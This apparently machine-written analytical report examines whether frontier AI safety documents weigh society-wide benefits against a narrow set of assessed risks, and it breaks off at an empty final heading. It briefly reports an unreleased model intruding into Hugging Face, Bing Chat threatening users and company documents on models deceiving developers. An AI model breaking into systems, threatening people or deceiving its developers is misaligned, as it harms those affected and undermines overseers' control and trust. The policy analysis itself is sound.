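# Detecting shifting scope between benefit claims and risk claims in frontier AI safety documents

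## What safety documents claim and what "scope" means

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish documents about the dangers of their models and the measures they take to contain those dangers. Some of these documents, and the announcements that accompany them, also describe the benefits the companies expect, such as faster science and better medicine. Sometimes the companies weigh the two and conclude that the benefits justify the risks.

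Critics object that when benefits are weighed against risks, the claimed benefits cover all of society, while the risks cover only a few technical pathways, such as a terrorist using a model to make a weapon. Defenders answer that the worst dangers deserve most of the attention. The mismatch has no settled name, but it can be called "scope shift", meaning a change in what claims cover between the benefit and risk sides of one argument.

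### Four kinds of document

A safety framework is a company-wide policy in which a developer names the severe risks it will assess and sets the thresholds at which it will add safeguards or hold a model back. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Companies use the titles "preparedness framework", "responsible scaling policy" and "frontier safety framework" for roughly the same thing. Most of these policies concentrate on risk categories that the company fixed in advance, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

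Frameworks began as voluntary policies, but laws now refer to them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that also requires a framework. New York's RAISE Act builds on these frameworks too, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The risks a company includes in its framework therefore affect what a regulator can later hold it to.

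A developer's own staff write its system card, which comes out with a particular model and supports the decision to launch it. Anthropic published one on September 1, 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model. The *System Card* (2026) covers seven areas, including cyberattack, the model's resistance to misuse, its welfare, and its scores on coding and healthcare benchmarks. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house, and findings from outside testers also informed the launch decision.

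Anthropic's risk reports cover the company's models together. Under its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company issues a report every three to six months, whether or not it has a new model to release. In-house experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. It supports the decision to continue developing and deploying models at all. The policy also requires a risk-benefit determination, in which the company explains whether and why the benefits justify the risks it has identified. This determination has to address benefit claims and risk claims together, even if other documents do not. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes that the US government require large developers to publish frameworks, system cards and six-monthly risk reports, but its list of minimum contents for those reports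 does not include a risk-benefit determination.

The fourth kind, the safety case, comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The developer writes it, an internal or outside reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator uses it to make a "go" or "no go" decision. Unlike a framework, which applies to the whole organisation, a safety case covers one system. The developer also has to defend the framework's thresholds in the safety case, by arguing that models below them are safe enough rather than just reporting that a model fell below them. In the paper's sketch of a safety case, the developer tries to show that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths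 is below one in ten million a year.

These types overlap in practice. Anthropic structures the chapter on misaligned models in its August 2026 *Risk Report* as an argument from eight numbered claims, one of which is that its threat modelling is sufficient, and this is very close to a safety case. A pure safety case needs no benefit claims because its conclusion concerns only safety, and without them there can be no scope shift between benefit and risk claims.

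### Six dimensions of scope

Buhl and colleagues use "scope" to mean the conditions under which a safety case holds: which model, with which safeguards, available to which users, and for how long. This report uses the word more broadly so that it also applies to benefit claims. Here, the scope of a claim is what it covers, described along six dimensions: the people affected, the level (model, use or society), the causal pathway, the time horizon, the baseline for comparison and the standard of evidence.

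An invented example shows how they work. Suppose a company writes of its new model:

> This model will speed up medical research and bring better treatment to patients around the world. In our pre-release test on making known biological weapons, it scored no higher than a novice with a search engine. We have therefore decided to release it.

The third sentence ties the other two to one conclusion, so their scopes ought to be comparable.

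| Dimension | Benefit sentence | Risk sentence |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Patients everywhere, most of whom will never use the model | Anyone whom an attack with a known agent could reach |
| Level | Society: the health of whole populations | The model: its answers to test questions |
| Causal pathway | Any route from the model to better treatment | One route: a novice follows the model's instructions and makes a known weapon |
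| Time horizon | Open-ended, perhaps decades | The model as it stood before release |
| Baseline | Unstated, apparently a world without the model | A novice with a search engine |
| Standard of evidence | A forecast | A measured score |

The sentences hardly differ on the first row, since a biological attack could in principle reach as many people as a medical advance. They differ in various ways on the other five rows.

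The benefit and risk claims differ in how many pathways they cover. The benefit could arrive through drug discovery, diagnosis or shorter hospital paperwork, and if one of these fails, the others still count. The risk claim covers a single threat model, the developers' term for a described route from an AI model to a particular harm. It excludes expert teams who design new weapons. It also excludes a doctor who trusts a wrong answer from the AI model, even though the benefit claim includes that doctor's patients.

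The company's benefit claims count everything that people will learn to do with the model over the years, but its risk claims rest on tests of the model as it stood on one date. Models gain abilities after release as users find better prompts and attach better tools. Buhl and colleagues allow for this in their sketch with a buffer for one year of expected improvement. After that year, the developer has to write a new safety case.

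A change in baseline is easier to miss. Absolute risk is the whole risk that a model poses after safeguards, while marginal risk is only what it adds to the risk from other tools or competitors' models. The invented test compares the model with a search engine, so its risk claim is marginal. The document then weighs this marginal risk against a total benefit, because the benefit sentence attributes all of the improvement in medical research to this model, even though research would have advanced without it, partly with the help of a rival's model.

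A measured score is better evidence than a forecast, and the company could fairly say that it took more care over the risk claim. But if a document requires tests only for risks, it leaves out harms that nobody yet knows how to test and still includes benefits that nobody has tested.

To repair the passage, the company could bring the scope of the two sentences closer together. It could narrow the benefit sentence, for instance to the model's score on a drug chemistry test, and put it beside the weapons score. Or it could widen the risk sentence to include what happens to patients when clinics rely on the model's mistakes. If it does neither, it could explain the difference so that readers can judge the reason.

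### Level: model, use and society

The level dimension follows a scheme from Google DeepMind researchers. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers, each adding more of the context that determines whether a capability causes harm. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including its outputs, training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, including whether it works better for some groups than for others. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

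Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example. A capability test can show how often a model gets facts wrong. Whether those errors deceive anyone depends on who is using the model, in what setting, and whether the application labels synthetic content, so evaluators need to study people as well as outputs. Whether the deceptions add up to a loss of trust in shared media depends on factors that no user session would reveal, such as the norms of public debate and the presence of fact-checking institutions. Some effects are too small to detect in any one person's use and become visible only across a population. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that capability evaluation is "critical, but insufficient".

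The boundaries between the layers are gradual. When a tester attacks a model to see whether it will produce something dangerous, the result describes a capability, but the effort the tester needed is evidence about human interaction. Evaluators can also work on all three layers at once, rather than in sequence.

The scheme is designed for safety evaluation, but it also covers benefits, since its systemic layer includes productivity and the question of who gains most from AI. In the invented example, a drug-chemistry score would be a benefit at the level of the model. If chemists found candidate drugs faster with the model than without it, that would be a benefit at the level of use, and longer lives in the population would be a benefit at the level of society. The weapons risk has the same three levels, which are the model's test answers, what a novice can accomplish in a laboratory with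 its help, and whether an attack succeeds against a society's defences. Anthropic addresses the level of society when it asks governments to invest in surveillance systems and stockpiles so that a biological attack is harder to carry out and easier to recover from.

A claim's subject does not determine its level. Medicine can appear as a benchmark score and bioweapons as a social problem. In the September system card, Anthropic reports the model's results on protein design and bioinformatics, as well as its tests of whether the model can help with weapons. Much of the evidence for both benefits and risks is at the capability level, so the two match reasonably well in level.

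### Scope is different from severity

A risk claim can be narrow in pathway even when the harm it describes is vast. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for models that could help create novel chemical or biological weapons, and a footnote specifies weapons whose consequences could equal or exceed those of COVID-19. Harm on that scale would touch every country, but the pathway to it is very specific: a well-resourced team uses the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, designs an agent and releases it.

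The reverse also occurs. Weidinger and colleagues mention the worry that widespread use of the same AI systems will make writing and research more uniform. That would affect a great many people by many routes but harm most of them only slightly.

Definitions of catastrophic risk mostly specify how severe a harm must be. Buhl and colleagues give as examples tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or "significant adverse disruption to the social and political order". A weapon could cause such disruption, but so, conceivably, could a slow collapse of trust in public information to which no single model output contributed very much. A company that assesses only catastrophic risks has therefore set a severity threshold but has not yet said which routes to harm it will examine. A critic can object that those routes are few without calling the resulting harms small,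 and the size of the harms does not by itself answer the objection.

### Where a shift can occur

In the invented example, the scope shifts within a single passage. This kind of shift is the easiest to catch because the reader sees both claims together. Adjacent sentences about benefits and risks do not always contain a shift. Anthropic's web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy opens with benefits for society and the economy, then mentions "new challenges and risks" without naming any pathway. The scope of the risks narrows only in the policy itself.

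When scope shifts within a document, the risk claim and the benefit claim are pages apart. In its first risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic examined particular threat models, began discussing the benefits of its operating as a frontier AI company on page 87, and gave its risk-benefit determination on page 91. To check such a determination, a reader has to remember what the earlier chapters covered and left out.

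Third, scope can shift between documents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a launch announcement, opens with achievements: large software migrations, two open problems in the physics of black holes, and a formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. It has a section on safety, but the detailed testing usually appears elsewhere. For the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic summarised its alignment results in the announcement and referred readers to the system card for the full assessment. The card's account of the tests begins with those under the Responsible Scaling Policy. A customer may read only the announcement and a safety researcher only the card, and each document may be internally consistent. Scope shifts between them only if the company uses both to support the same conclusion, such as that it was right to release the model. An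 auditor has to establish that the company does this before comparing the claims.

A mismatch in any of these places can have ordinary causes, so it does not prove that anyone meant to mislead. Anthropic writes in its policy that catastrophic risks are not the only risks it considers important, and that its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns, so the framework's list of risks may be short because the company deals with others elsewhere. Laws such as SB 53 also push companies to write about particular categories of harm, and some harms have no good tests yet. A reader who weighs the world's health against one test score is still making an unsound comparison, whether or not anyone intended it. But a critic who alleges intent needs evidence from outside the text, such as earlier drafts or a company's refusal to correct the comparison after someone pointed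 out the problem.

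## The case that mismatched scope misleads

Several critics each argue for part of the case against mismatched scope, though most of them write about risks and say little about benefits. In its strongest form, their combined case runs as follows:

1. A company that decides to release a model compares the model's benefits with its risks.
2. Nobody can fairly compare two totals that cover different sets of effects.
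3. The benefit total covers effects across society, while the risk total leaves out many social harms. Many of those harms arise through the same channels as the claimed benefits. Software that makes a firm more productive can also cost its staff their jobs, and a model persuasive enough to teach a reluctant student is persuasive enough to mislead one.
4. The comparison therefore favours release.

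A little algebra shows why the error runs in one direction. Let G stand for all of a model's benefits and L for all of its harms. The company counts every benefit but only some of the harms, C. It reports a net benefit of G − C when the true figure is G − L, so it overstates the result by L − C, the size of the harms it left out. That amount cannot fall below zero, so leaving harms out can only make release look better. (If the company has also overlooked some benefits, the two errors partly cancel.)

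The error does not always change the decision. Suppose the benefits are worth 100 units and the assessed risks 30. Omitted harms would reverse the result only if they exceeded 70. To show that a release was wrong, a critic therefore has to show that the omitted harms were that large. But a company that holds a model back can ignore the omitted harms if the assessed risks alone exceed the benefits, because counting them would only strengthen its case.

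### Where companies weigh benefits against risks

Some companies openly weigh benefits against risks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers explain that they work on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) because they believe it has "tremendous benefits that outweigh these risks", provided developers take precautions. AGI is roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks. The benefits they list are higher living standards across the world, deeper human knowledge and lower barriers to innovation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Congress that the benefits of his company's tools so far "vastly outweigh the risks", in testimony that De, Lima and Zou quote in *What is Safety?* (2026).

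Neither statement is a decision about a particular model, though. If a company only applies the thresholds in its safety framework, without asking how useful the model is, it isn't comparing benefits with risks and the critics' argument does not apply. The argument still applies to explicit weighings, such as Anthropic's risk-benefit determination, and to general justifications like Google DeepMind's. A critic might reply that companies had the benefits in mind when they chose their thresholds, but that claim would need its own evidence.

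The demand for equal coverage has a precedent in American regulation. In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, Rascoff and Revesz (2002) examined the practice of checking whether a rule that reduces one health risk will increase others. They liked the basic idea but found that officials applied it one-sidedly, counting a rule's harmful side effects and ignoring its helpful ones. This omission made regulation look worse, whereas in the AI case it makes release look better. Rascoff and Revesz proposed adding the missing benefits, which suggests that a one-sided comparison is no reason to stop counting side effects.

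The risk side is narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery as prominent risks that existing frameworks emphasize less. Companies have reasons to be selective, mainly the severity of the risks they choose.

Some of the evidence for shared channels comes from Google DeepMind researchers, who describe many dangerous capabilities as "dual use", meaning that the same ability brings benefits and makes misuse possible. They propose telling the two apart and blocking only the misuse. This could work for weapons, where a filter can refuse a terrorist's question and answer a pharmacist's. But it cannot work for job losses, because the same employer saves on wages and lays people off while using the product as intended. Safeguards against misuse would therefore not reduce some of the harms that frameworks leave out.

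*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclosed, includes Microsoft's annual filing from August 2018. In one paragraph, the company envisioned AI that would make customers more productive at work and at home, then described AI's impact on employment, privacy and human rights as a source of controversy that could damage its brand. The filing is not a safety document, and its wording reflects its purpose of informing investors. But it shows how easily a company can count productivity as a gain for society while treating the matching loss of jobs as a business risk.

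### Safety as a property of the model

Most of the critics start with the word "safety". They think companies and experts assess the model when they should assess the whole system of people, software and institutions it operates in.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) argues this from system safety, an engineering discipline concerned with hazards in software-based systems. The discipline treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and their working rules, so examining one component can't establish it. Reliability is a property of components, and Dobbe shows that a system can have either property without the other. An accurate facial recognition system can be reliable but unsafe when someone uses it to persecute a minority. Weather models make mistakes, but flights stay safe because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes. By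 this reasoning, a test showing that a model seldom gives harmful answers is evidence that the model is reliable, but doesn't establish that it is safe.

Dobbe does not discuss benefit claims, but the same reasoning applies to them. A model cannot cure patients until a hospital has fitted it into the work of doctors and nurses. A company that relies on the surrounding system to produce benefits therefore has no good reason to ignore that system when it assesses risks.

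Dobbe criticises the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a document by 96 experts rather than a company's framework. The report lists social risks, including labour market disruption, loss of privacy and environmental damage, but it defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs and concentrates on technical remedies. Dobbe objects that this draws the boundary of the system too narrowly and leaves out remedies such as user training or bans on particular uses.

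De and colleagues found something similar in companies' own writing. They analysed the content and framing of 75 public safety documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, collected by July 2025. The companies named a wide range of risks, from bias and misinformation to bioweapons and models that deceive their developers, which counts against any simple claim that they ignore social harms. But their responses to these risks were largely technical, such as monitoring and "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The companies also left unclear who would face consequences when harm occurred.

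De and colleagues call their method interpretive and do not claim that their findings generalise. Most of the documents they studied were blog-style updates and opinion pieces. This matters for scope because a company can acknowledge a harm in a blog post and leave it out of the framework it uses for decisions. A company may discuss many more risks than the ones that can delay a launch, and only the risks that can delay a launch affect the comparison.

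*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) examines the power to choose that list and argues that safety frameworks provide security rather than safety. An international standard defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where society's current values determine what is tolerable. Security in computing usually means enforcing a policy that the system's owner wrote. Singhal classes the frameworks as security because the developer selects the risk categories, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. In one of the paper's examples, a gun in a locked safe is secure, but a society becomes safe from guns through its laws, training and norms.

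Singhal grants that safeguards on the model are necessary and leaves open how well they work. The argument is about definitions, so it can prove only a limited amount here. A company could rename its document a "security framework" and still weigh the same few risks against the same broad benefits. The point about who decides is more damaging, because the company that wants to release the model also chooses which harms can count against releasing it.

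Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, disagree with Dobbe about what should replace the narrow view. They want AI safety to include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and they reject the idea that it is a branch of safety engineering. Defining it that way would exclude philosophical work on whether AI systems might seek power and many proposals for regulation, because neither uses engineering methods. They list Dobbe's earlier work among the writings that link AI safety to safety engineering. The dispute is mostly about method, since Dobbe's kind of engineering already includes laws and organisations.

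Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject a definition limited to catastrophic risks from future systems. They argue that catastrophic and everyday harms often have common causes. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text it learned from. Likewise, an AI-assisted collapse of democracy would be a larger version of harms to elections and public debate that researchers already study. If they are right, a company that studies the extreme case already has some of the knowledge it needs to assess the ordinary one. They add that a catastrophe-only definition could let developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation, a practice known as "safety-washing". They present this as a danger but do not measure how often it happens.

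### Proof for harms, forecasts for benefits

Critics also complain that anyone who warns of a harm has to demonstrate it, while anyone who promises a benefit need only predict it. The two halves of this complaint come from different authors.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the existing evidence about AI harms is skewed. They are answering politicians, investors and academics who want strong evidence before governments restrict AI. California's governor, for example, wrote in his veto of SB 1047, an AI safety bill, that policy must rest on empirical evidence and science. Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but some harms are much easier to measure than others. Developers can readily find and train away openly hostile statements about a group, while subtler biases persist in the way a model describes people.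 Companies also withhold important facts. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023.

Researchers' own priorities may add to the skew. Casper and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, which found values related to performance far more often than user rights and ethical principles. They infer that the field may be inclined to produce more evidence of AI's benefits than of its harms. This evidence is suggestive at best, because reporting higher accuracy is not the same as measuring a benefit to society. Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should respond to missing evidence by requiring developers to document and report more, instead of waiting.

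*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) provides evidence on benefit claims from six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, where 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony. Industry witnesses often described benefits that did not yet exist. Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that its current systems could not. At a later hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, included curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. In Leach's reading, senators came to treat the benefits as proven and as a reason to tolerate present harms, such as automated scams against older people.

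Leach quotes representative examples but does not count how often this happened. The complaint does not depend on how the forecasts turn out, because even if AI does cure cancer, the cure was only a forecast when the senators compared it with the scams.

Neither work is about safety frameworks, and the complaint applies only partly to these frameworks. Companies plan for catastrophes that have never occurred, so they evidently do not require proof of past harm before listing a risk. Scams already have victims, so lack of proof cannot be why a framework omits them. The complaint applies better at a later stage, when a company relies on test results for risks but on forecasts for benefits, as in the invented announcement about medical research.

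Among these critics, only Leach makes benefit claims a main subject:

| Work | Main target | What it says about benefit claims |
|---|---|---|
| Leach | Senate hearings | Speakers treated speculative benefits as proven and used them to outweigh harms |
| Casper and colleagues | Demands for evidence before regulation | Research may highlight benefits more than harms |
| De and colleagues | Companies' public writing on safety | They quote Altman's claim but do not analyse it |
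| Harding and Kirk-Giannini | Definitions of AI safety | They place work on human flourishing outside the field |
| Dobbe | International AI Safety Report | Criticises only the treatment of risks |
| Singhal | Safety frameworks and related laws | Criticises only the treatment of risks |

The last two support the claim that risk assessments are too narrow, but neither author takes the further step of concluding that this narrowness makes a comparison with benefits misleading.

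### Benefits that already include the harms

The premise about shared channels is the weakest of the three. Critics need it to argue that the omitted harms are large, since AI that raises productivity enough to transform living standards will presumably also disrupt many jobs. But when a harm and a benefit share a channel, a company may already have subtracted one from the other. An economist who forecasts national income allows for the output lost while laid-off workers look for new jobs. If a company cited that forecast as its benefit and a critic then added the same lost output to the risks, the critic would be counting it twice.

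A critic can check this by asking whether the company would have to lower its benefit claim if the harm doubled. Google DeepMind's prediction of higher living standards probably passes this test for job losses, because people who lose their work have lower living standards. Its prediction of lower barriers to innovation fails the test for fraud, because new scams would also become easier to invent and the prediction would still hold however many people lost money to them. The premise therefore holds for only some benefit claims, so the critic has to test each one.

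Even a benefit claim that allows for losses can hide who bears them. Average living standards can rise while a minority becomes much poorer, and the overall gain does not settle whether benefits to many people justify heavy losses for a few. Leach makes the related complaint that speakers at the hearings largely treated AI's benefits as a good for everyone and did not examine whether a small group might collect most of them.

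None of these critics measures the omitted harms and compares them with the claimed benefits. Their argument shows that a company has not supported its conclusion when it weighs broad benefits against narrow risks. The conclusion could still be true, because the benefits might exceed all the harms.

### When a company declares what it leaves out

Defenders can object that a company deceives nobody if it announces that it assesses only catastrophic risks, because readers who care about job losses then know to look elsewhere. This is a good answer to an accusation of dishonesty, since a risk assessment with a stated limit contains no false claim about risks outside it.

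Disclosing a limited scope does not fully justify the final comparison of benefits and risks. Suppose a company writes on page 3 that it assesses only catastrophic risks, and on page 90 that the benefits of its model outweigh the risks. The company has supported only the claim that the benefits outweigh the catastrophic risks it assessed, which leaves open whether they also outweigh the other risks. A careful reader can use the notice on page 3 to spot this gap but not to fill it, because the company holds most of the data on how people use the model.

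Readers may also forget the limit when they repeat the conclusion. The senators in Leach's study repeated the promise of a cancer cure without Altman's caveat. That caveat concerned benefits, so the case is only an analogy, but a limit on the risk assessment could be lost in the same way. Singhal similarly worries that people who hear that a model meets a safety framework will wrongly assume it is safe in general. That worry is plausible, though Singhal did not test what readers believe.

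The objection succeeds if the company repeats the limit in its conclusion. It could write that the benefits outweigh the catastrophic risks it assessed, and that it has not weighed the model's effects on employment or education. Readers might still find this comparison too narrow to justify a release, but they would know what it covered.

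## The case for assessing only selected risks

The fullest explanation of why companies assess only a short list of risks comes from *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum assumes that many developers already have ordinary policies for a broad range of risks. It presents safety frameworks as extra scrutiny for dangers that those policies may not handle well.

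### Which risks get the extra scrutiny

The Forum reserves this layer for risks with four features. The model has to add to the danger, so a risk would not qualify if the model only repeats what a search engine finds. The harm has to be severe and large in scale, meaning serious harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. A credible pathway has to lead from the model to the harm, although the harm may be unlikely. The effects have to be sudden or potentially irreversible, because developers may have no time to respond once the harm begins.

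Most of the social harms that critics want companies to count would be severe enough to include. Mass layoffs, for example, could easily cost tens of billions of dollars, and there is a credible pathway to them. Such harms are excluded mainly because they would probably happen gradually, which gives governments and employers time to react. This is a reasonable basis for treating them differently from a pandemic. But the Forum's wording is "instantaneous or potentially irreversible", and some slow harms are hard to undo. If a profession stops training juniors because a model does their work, its skills could be gone by the time anyone wants them back. A company that leaves out such a harm has to argue that it would be both slow and reversible.

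The Forum also points out that governments nearly everywhere recognise the dangers of weapons and large cyberattacks, while culture shapes how people see many other AI risks. A company that assesses only the first group makes fewer contested value judgements on the public's behalf. Nearly everyone agrees that an engineered plague would be bad, but people disagree about when political persuasion becomes manipulation.

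The Forum itself describes a weakness in one of the four features. If every developer counts only what its own model adds to existing danger, many small increases can add up to a large one without any model crossing a threshold. The Forum calls this "risk creep" and treats the choice of baseline as an open problem.

### Thresholds need something to measure

The thresholds in a safety framework work as if-then rules, which are useful only if someone can check the condition before release.

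An earlier brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), compares several things a developer could check. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. An estimate of the likelihood and size of the harm would be a much better guide. Aviation regulators set limits of this kind, such as an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do this because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little comparable history, so most set thresholds for capabilities instead.

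Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model crosses one threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Testers question the model about five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group uses the results to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold.

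Testers can find out which office tasks a model completes, but not how many people will lose their jobs, because layoffs also depend on what the model costs, how employers reorganise and whether demand for the work grows. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), a paper that proposes a computable measure of welfare for AI governance, reports that no existing governance framework has an enforceable, quantitative threshold for social and economic stability, and treats this as a gap to fill. But even a good measure of national welfare would produce results too late for a company to use in deciding whether to launch a model, and changes in national welfare would be hard to trace to one model.

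The measurability argument is therefore a good reason not to set thresholds for social outcomes, but a weaker reason not to set them for the capabilities behind those outcomes. The biological test measures an ability, and a threat model connects that ability to deaths. A developer could likewise test whether a model can do a week of bookkeeping without supervision, and respond to a pass by studying likely layoffs or slowing the release. OpenAI already defines its threshold for AI self-improvement in terms of work, namely whether a model is equivalent to giving each of the company's researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This is easier to measure inside one company than across an economy, but it shows that developers can write such thresholds when they think the danger warrants one.

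Requiring that risks be measurable can also leave out some of the worst harms. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its main tracked categories in 2025, partly because researchers cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It placed the subject in a category for further research and still builds safeguards against dangerous nuclear requests. But a nuclear weapon could kill hundreds of thousands of people, so the tracked list does not necessarily include every catastrophic danger.

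A measurable threshold can have real consequences. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack, which required stronger safeguards. OpenAI could point to a written threshold and to evidence that the model had met it, which no company could have done for a vague worry about "harm to society".

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to the same design because it applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. A breach of the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 gives that objection some support even within cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the intruder was an unreleased OpenAI model other than Astra. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, so the model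 that broke in had not received that rating. The breach shows that a model can cause a serious incident without first receiving the highest rating. It does not show that the threshold was in the wrong place, because the intrusion was far less destructive than the catastrophes the framework is for.

### Attention for the worst harms

OpenAI gives another reason for selectivity in a footnote. The company counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says it set the bar this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The Forum makes the same point about resources, and adds that sorting risks into tiers lets companies keep innovating.

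Testing for catastrophic risks is expensive. OpenAI's deeper investigations can include laboratory studies and attempts by outside experts to misuse a model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company also paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training, in August 2026 while it strengthened safeguards. No company could do all this for every harm on a list of fifty. Only a few people approve a launch, and if they had to read fifty reports of equal length, they might miss the alarming paragraph in the one about pathogens.

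This supports spending more effort on some harms than on others, but it does not require leaving any out. A company can study pathogens for months and cover fraud in two pages. OpenAI has an intermediate tier of "Research Categories" for dangers that it wants to understand better before setting thresholds. Not all risks compete for the same staff, since an economist who estimates job losses is not taking time away from virology. Risks compete mainly for the attention of senior decision-makers, and neither OpenAI nor the Forum offers evidence that a longer list makes those people worse at controlling the gravest risks. The concern is plausible, and whether it is correct probably depends on how much longer the list becomes.

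### A framework is not a balance sheet

Defenders can also say that critics misunderstand the purpose of a safety framework. A fire inspector can approve a theatre's exits without deciding whether the town needs a theatre. Likewise, a company can decide what safeguards a dangerous model needs without adding up all its benefits and harms.

The Forum's position on benefits fits this view. The Forum lists the balance between risk and benefit as unfinished work, and says the final decision about acceptable trade-offs needs public discussion, a range of stakeholders and suitable governance. On this account, developers can be open about their thresholds but should not decide alone which trade-offs are acceptable.

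The defence of assessing only selected risks works well for a document that only sets safeguards. The rule "if a model can help a novice make a known pathogen, do not release it until safeguards block that help" concerns one danger and one response. Evidence about layoffs or loneliness would not change whether the safeguards block the help, so leaving it out does not mislead readers. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, mostly limits itself to setting safeguards. Its instruction for a model in the lowest risk band is "Deploy", but a note explains that the measures concern catastrophic risks only and that final deployment decisions may also consider other factors.

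The case for assessing only selected risks is weaker once a company also argues, in the same document, that benefits across society justify the release. The company is then like an inspector who argues that the theatre is good for the town, which makes noise and traffic relevant. The earlier arguments don't justify comparing society-wide benefits with only selected risks. If unmeasured harms are left out because nobody can test for them before launch, unmeasured cures should be left out too. The attention argument explains why a company ran fewer tests for fraud, but a rough estimate of fraud can still belong in the comparison, as rough forecasts of economic growth do. A company that agrees with the Forum that the public should settle the trade-off also has a reason to be cautious about announcing the result itself.

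### Does governance count benefits too little?

Fourie (2025) sees the opposite imbalance, arguing in *Deciding How to Respond* that the EU's AI Act has no mechanism for assessing benefits to society alongside risks. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and attaches duties to each. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the law, which Fourie also examines, set out six policy problems. Only one concerned the danger of missing AI's benefits, and the Commission framed that one narrowly, in terms of Europe's global competitiveness. Fourie reads even the Act's "sandboxes", where companies can try out AI under supervision, as a way to manage uncertainty and reduce paperwork, with no aim of increasing public benefit.

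*New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk* (2024), a comment in the journal *Nature Medicine*, makes a similar complaint and adds that ignoring benefits could hinder new technology while failing to protect the public. In medicine, for example, delaying a useful diagnostic tool also harms patients. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, has an interest in related criticisms. Its *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024) publicised a legal study by Martin Ebers that warned of overregulation and unjustified compliance costs. CCIA's interest helps explain why this side of the argument gets publicity, though it does not make the study wrong.

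A company's comparison of benefits and risks is incomplete if it omits a harm, even when the AI Act omits a benefit. A defender might conclude that companies only restore a balance the law has upset when they emphasise benefits, but making law and deciding whether to release a product are different decisions. A regulator may well overlook the value of a product that nobody has launched. The company selling it is unlikely to, because its revenue depends on customers finding the product useful.

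Fourie's paper gives little support for assessing only a narrow list of risks. He supports the risk-based approach but wants to add a process in which policymakers and the public discuss how AI could expand people's capabilities and opportunities. He also warns that companies left to regulate themselves can turn regulation to their advantage. He notes that AI use linked to higher productivity might also be linked to loss of skill over a longer period, treating the benefit and the harm alike.

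Risk-based law can miss harms as well as benefits. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the approach often fails to account for the full range of bad experiences that AI causes, and that its risk categories reflect existing power structures. If the approach misses both harms and benefits, the remedy is a broader account of AI's effects on people, because adding only the benefits would still leave out some harms.

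### Who covers the remaining harms

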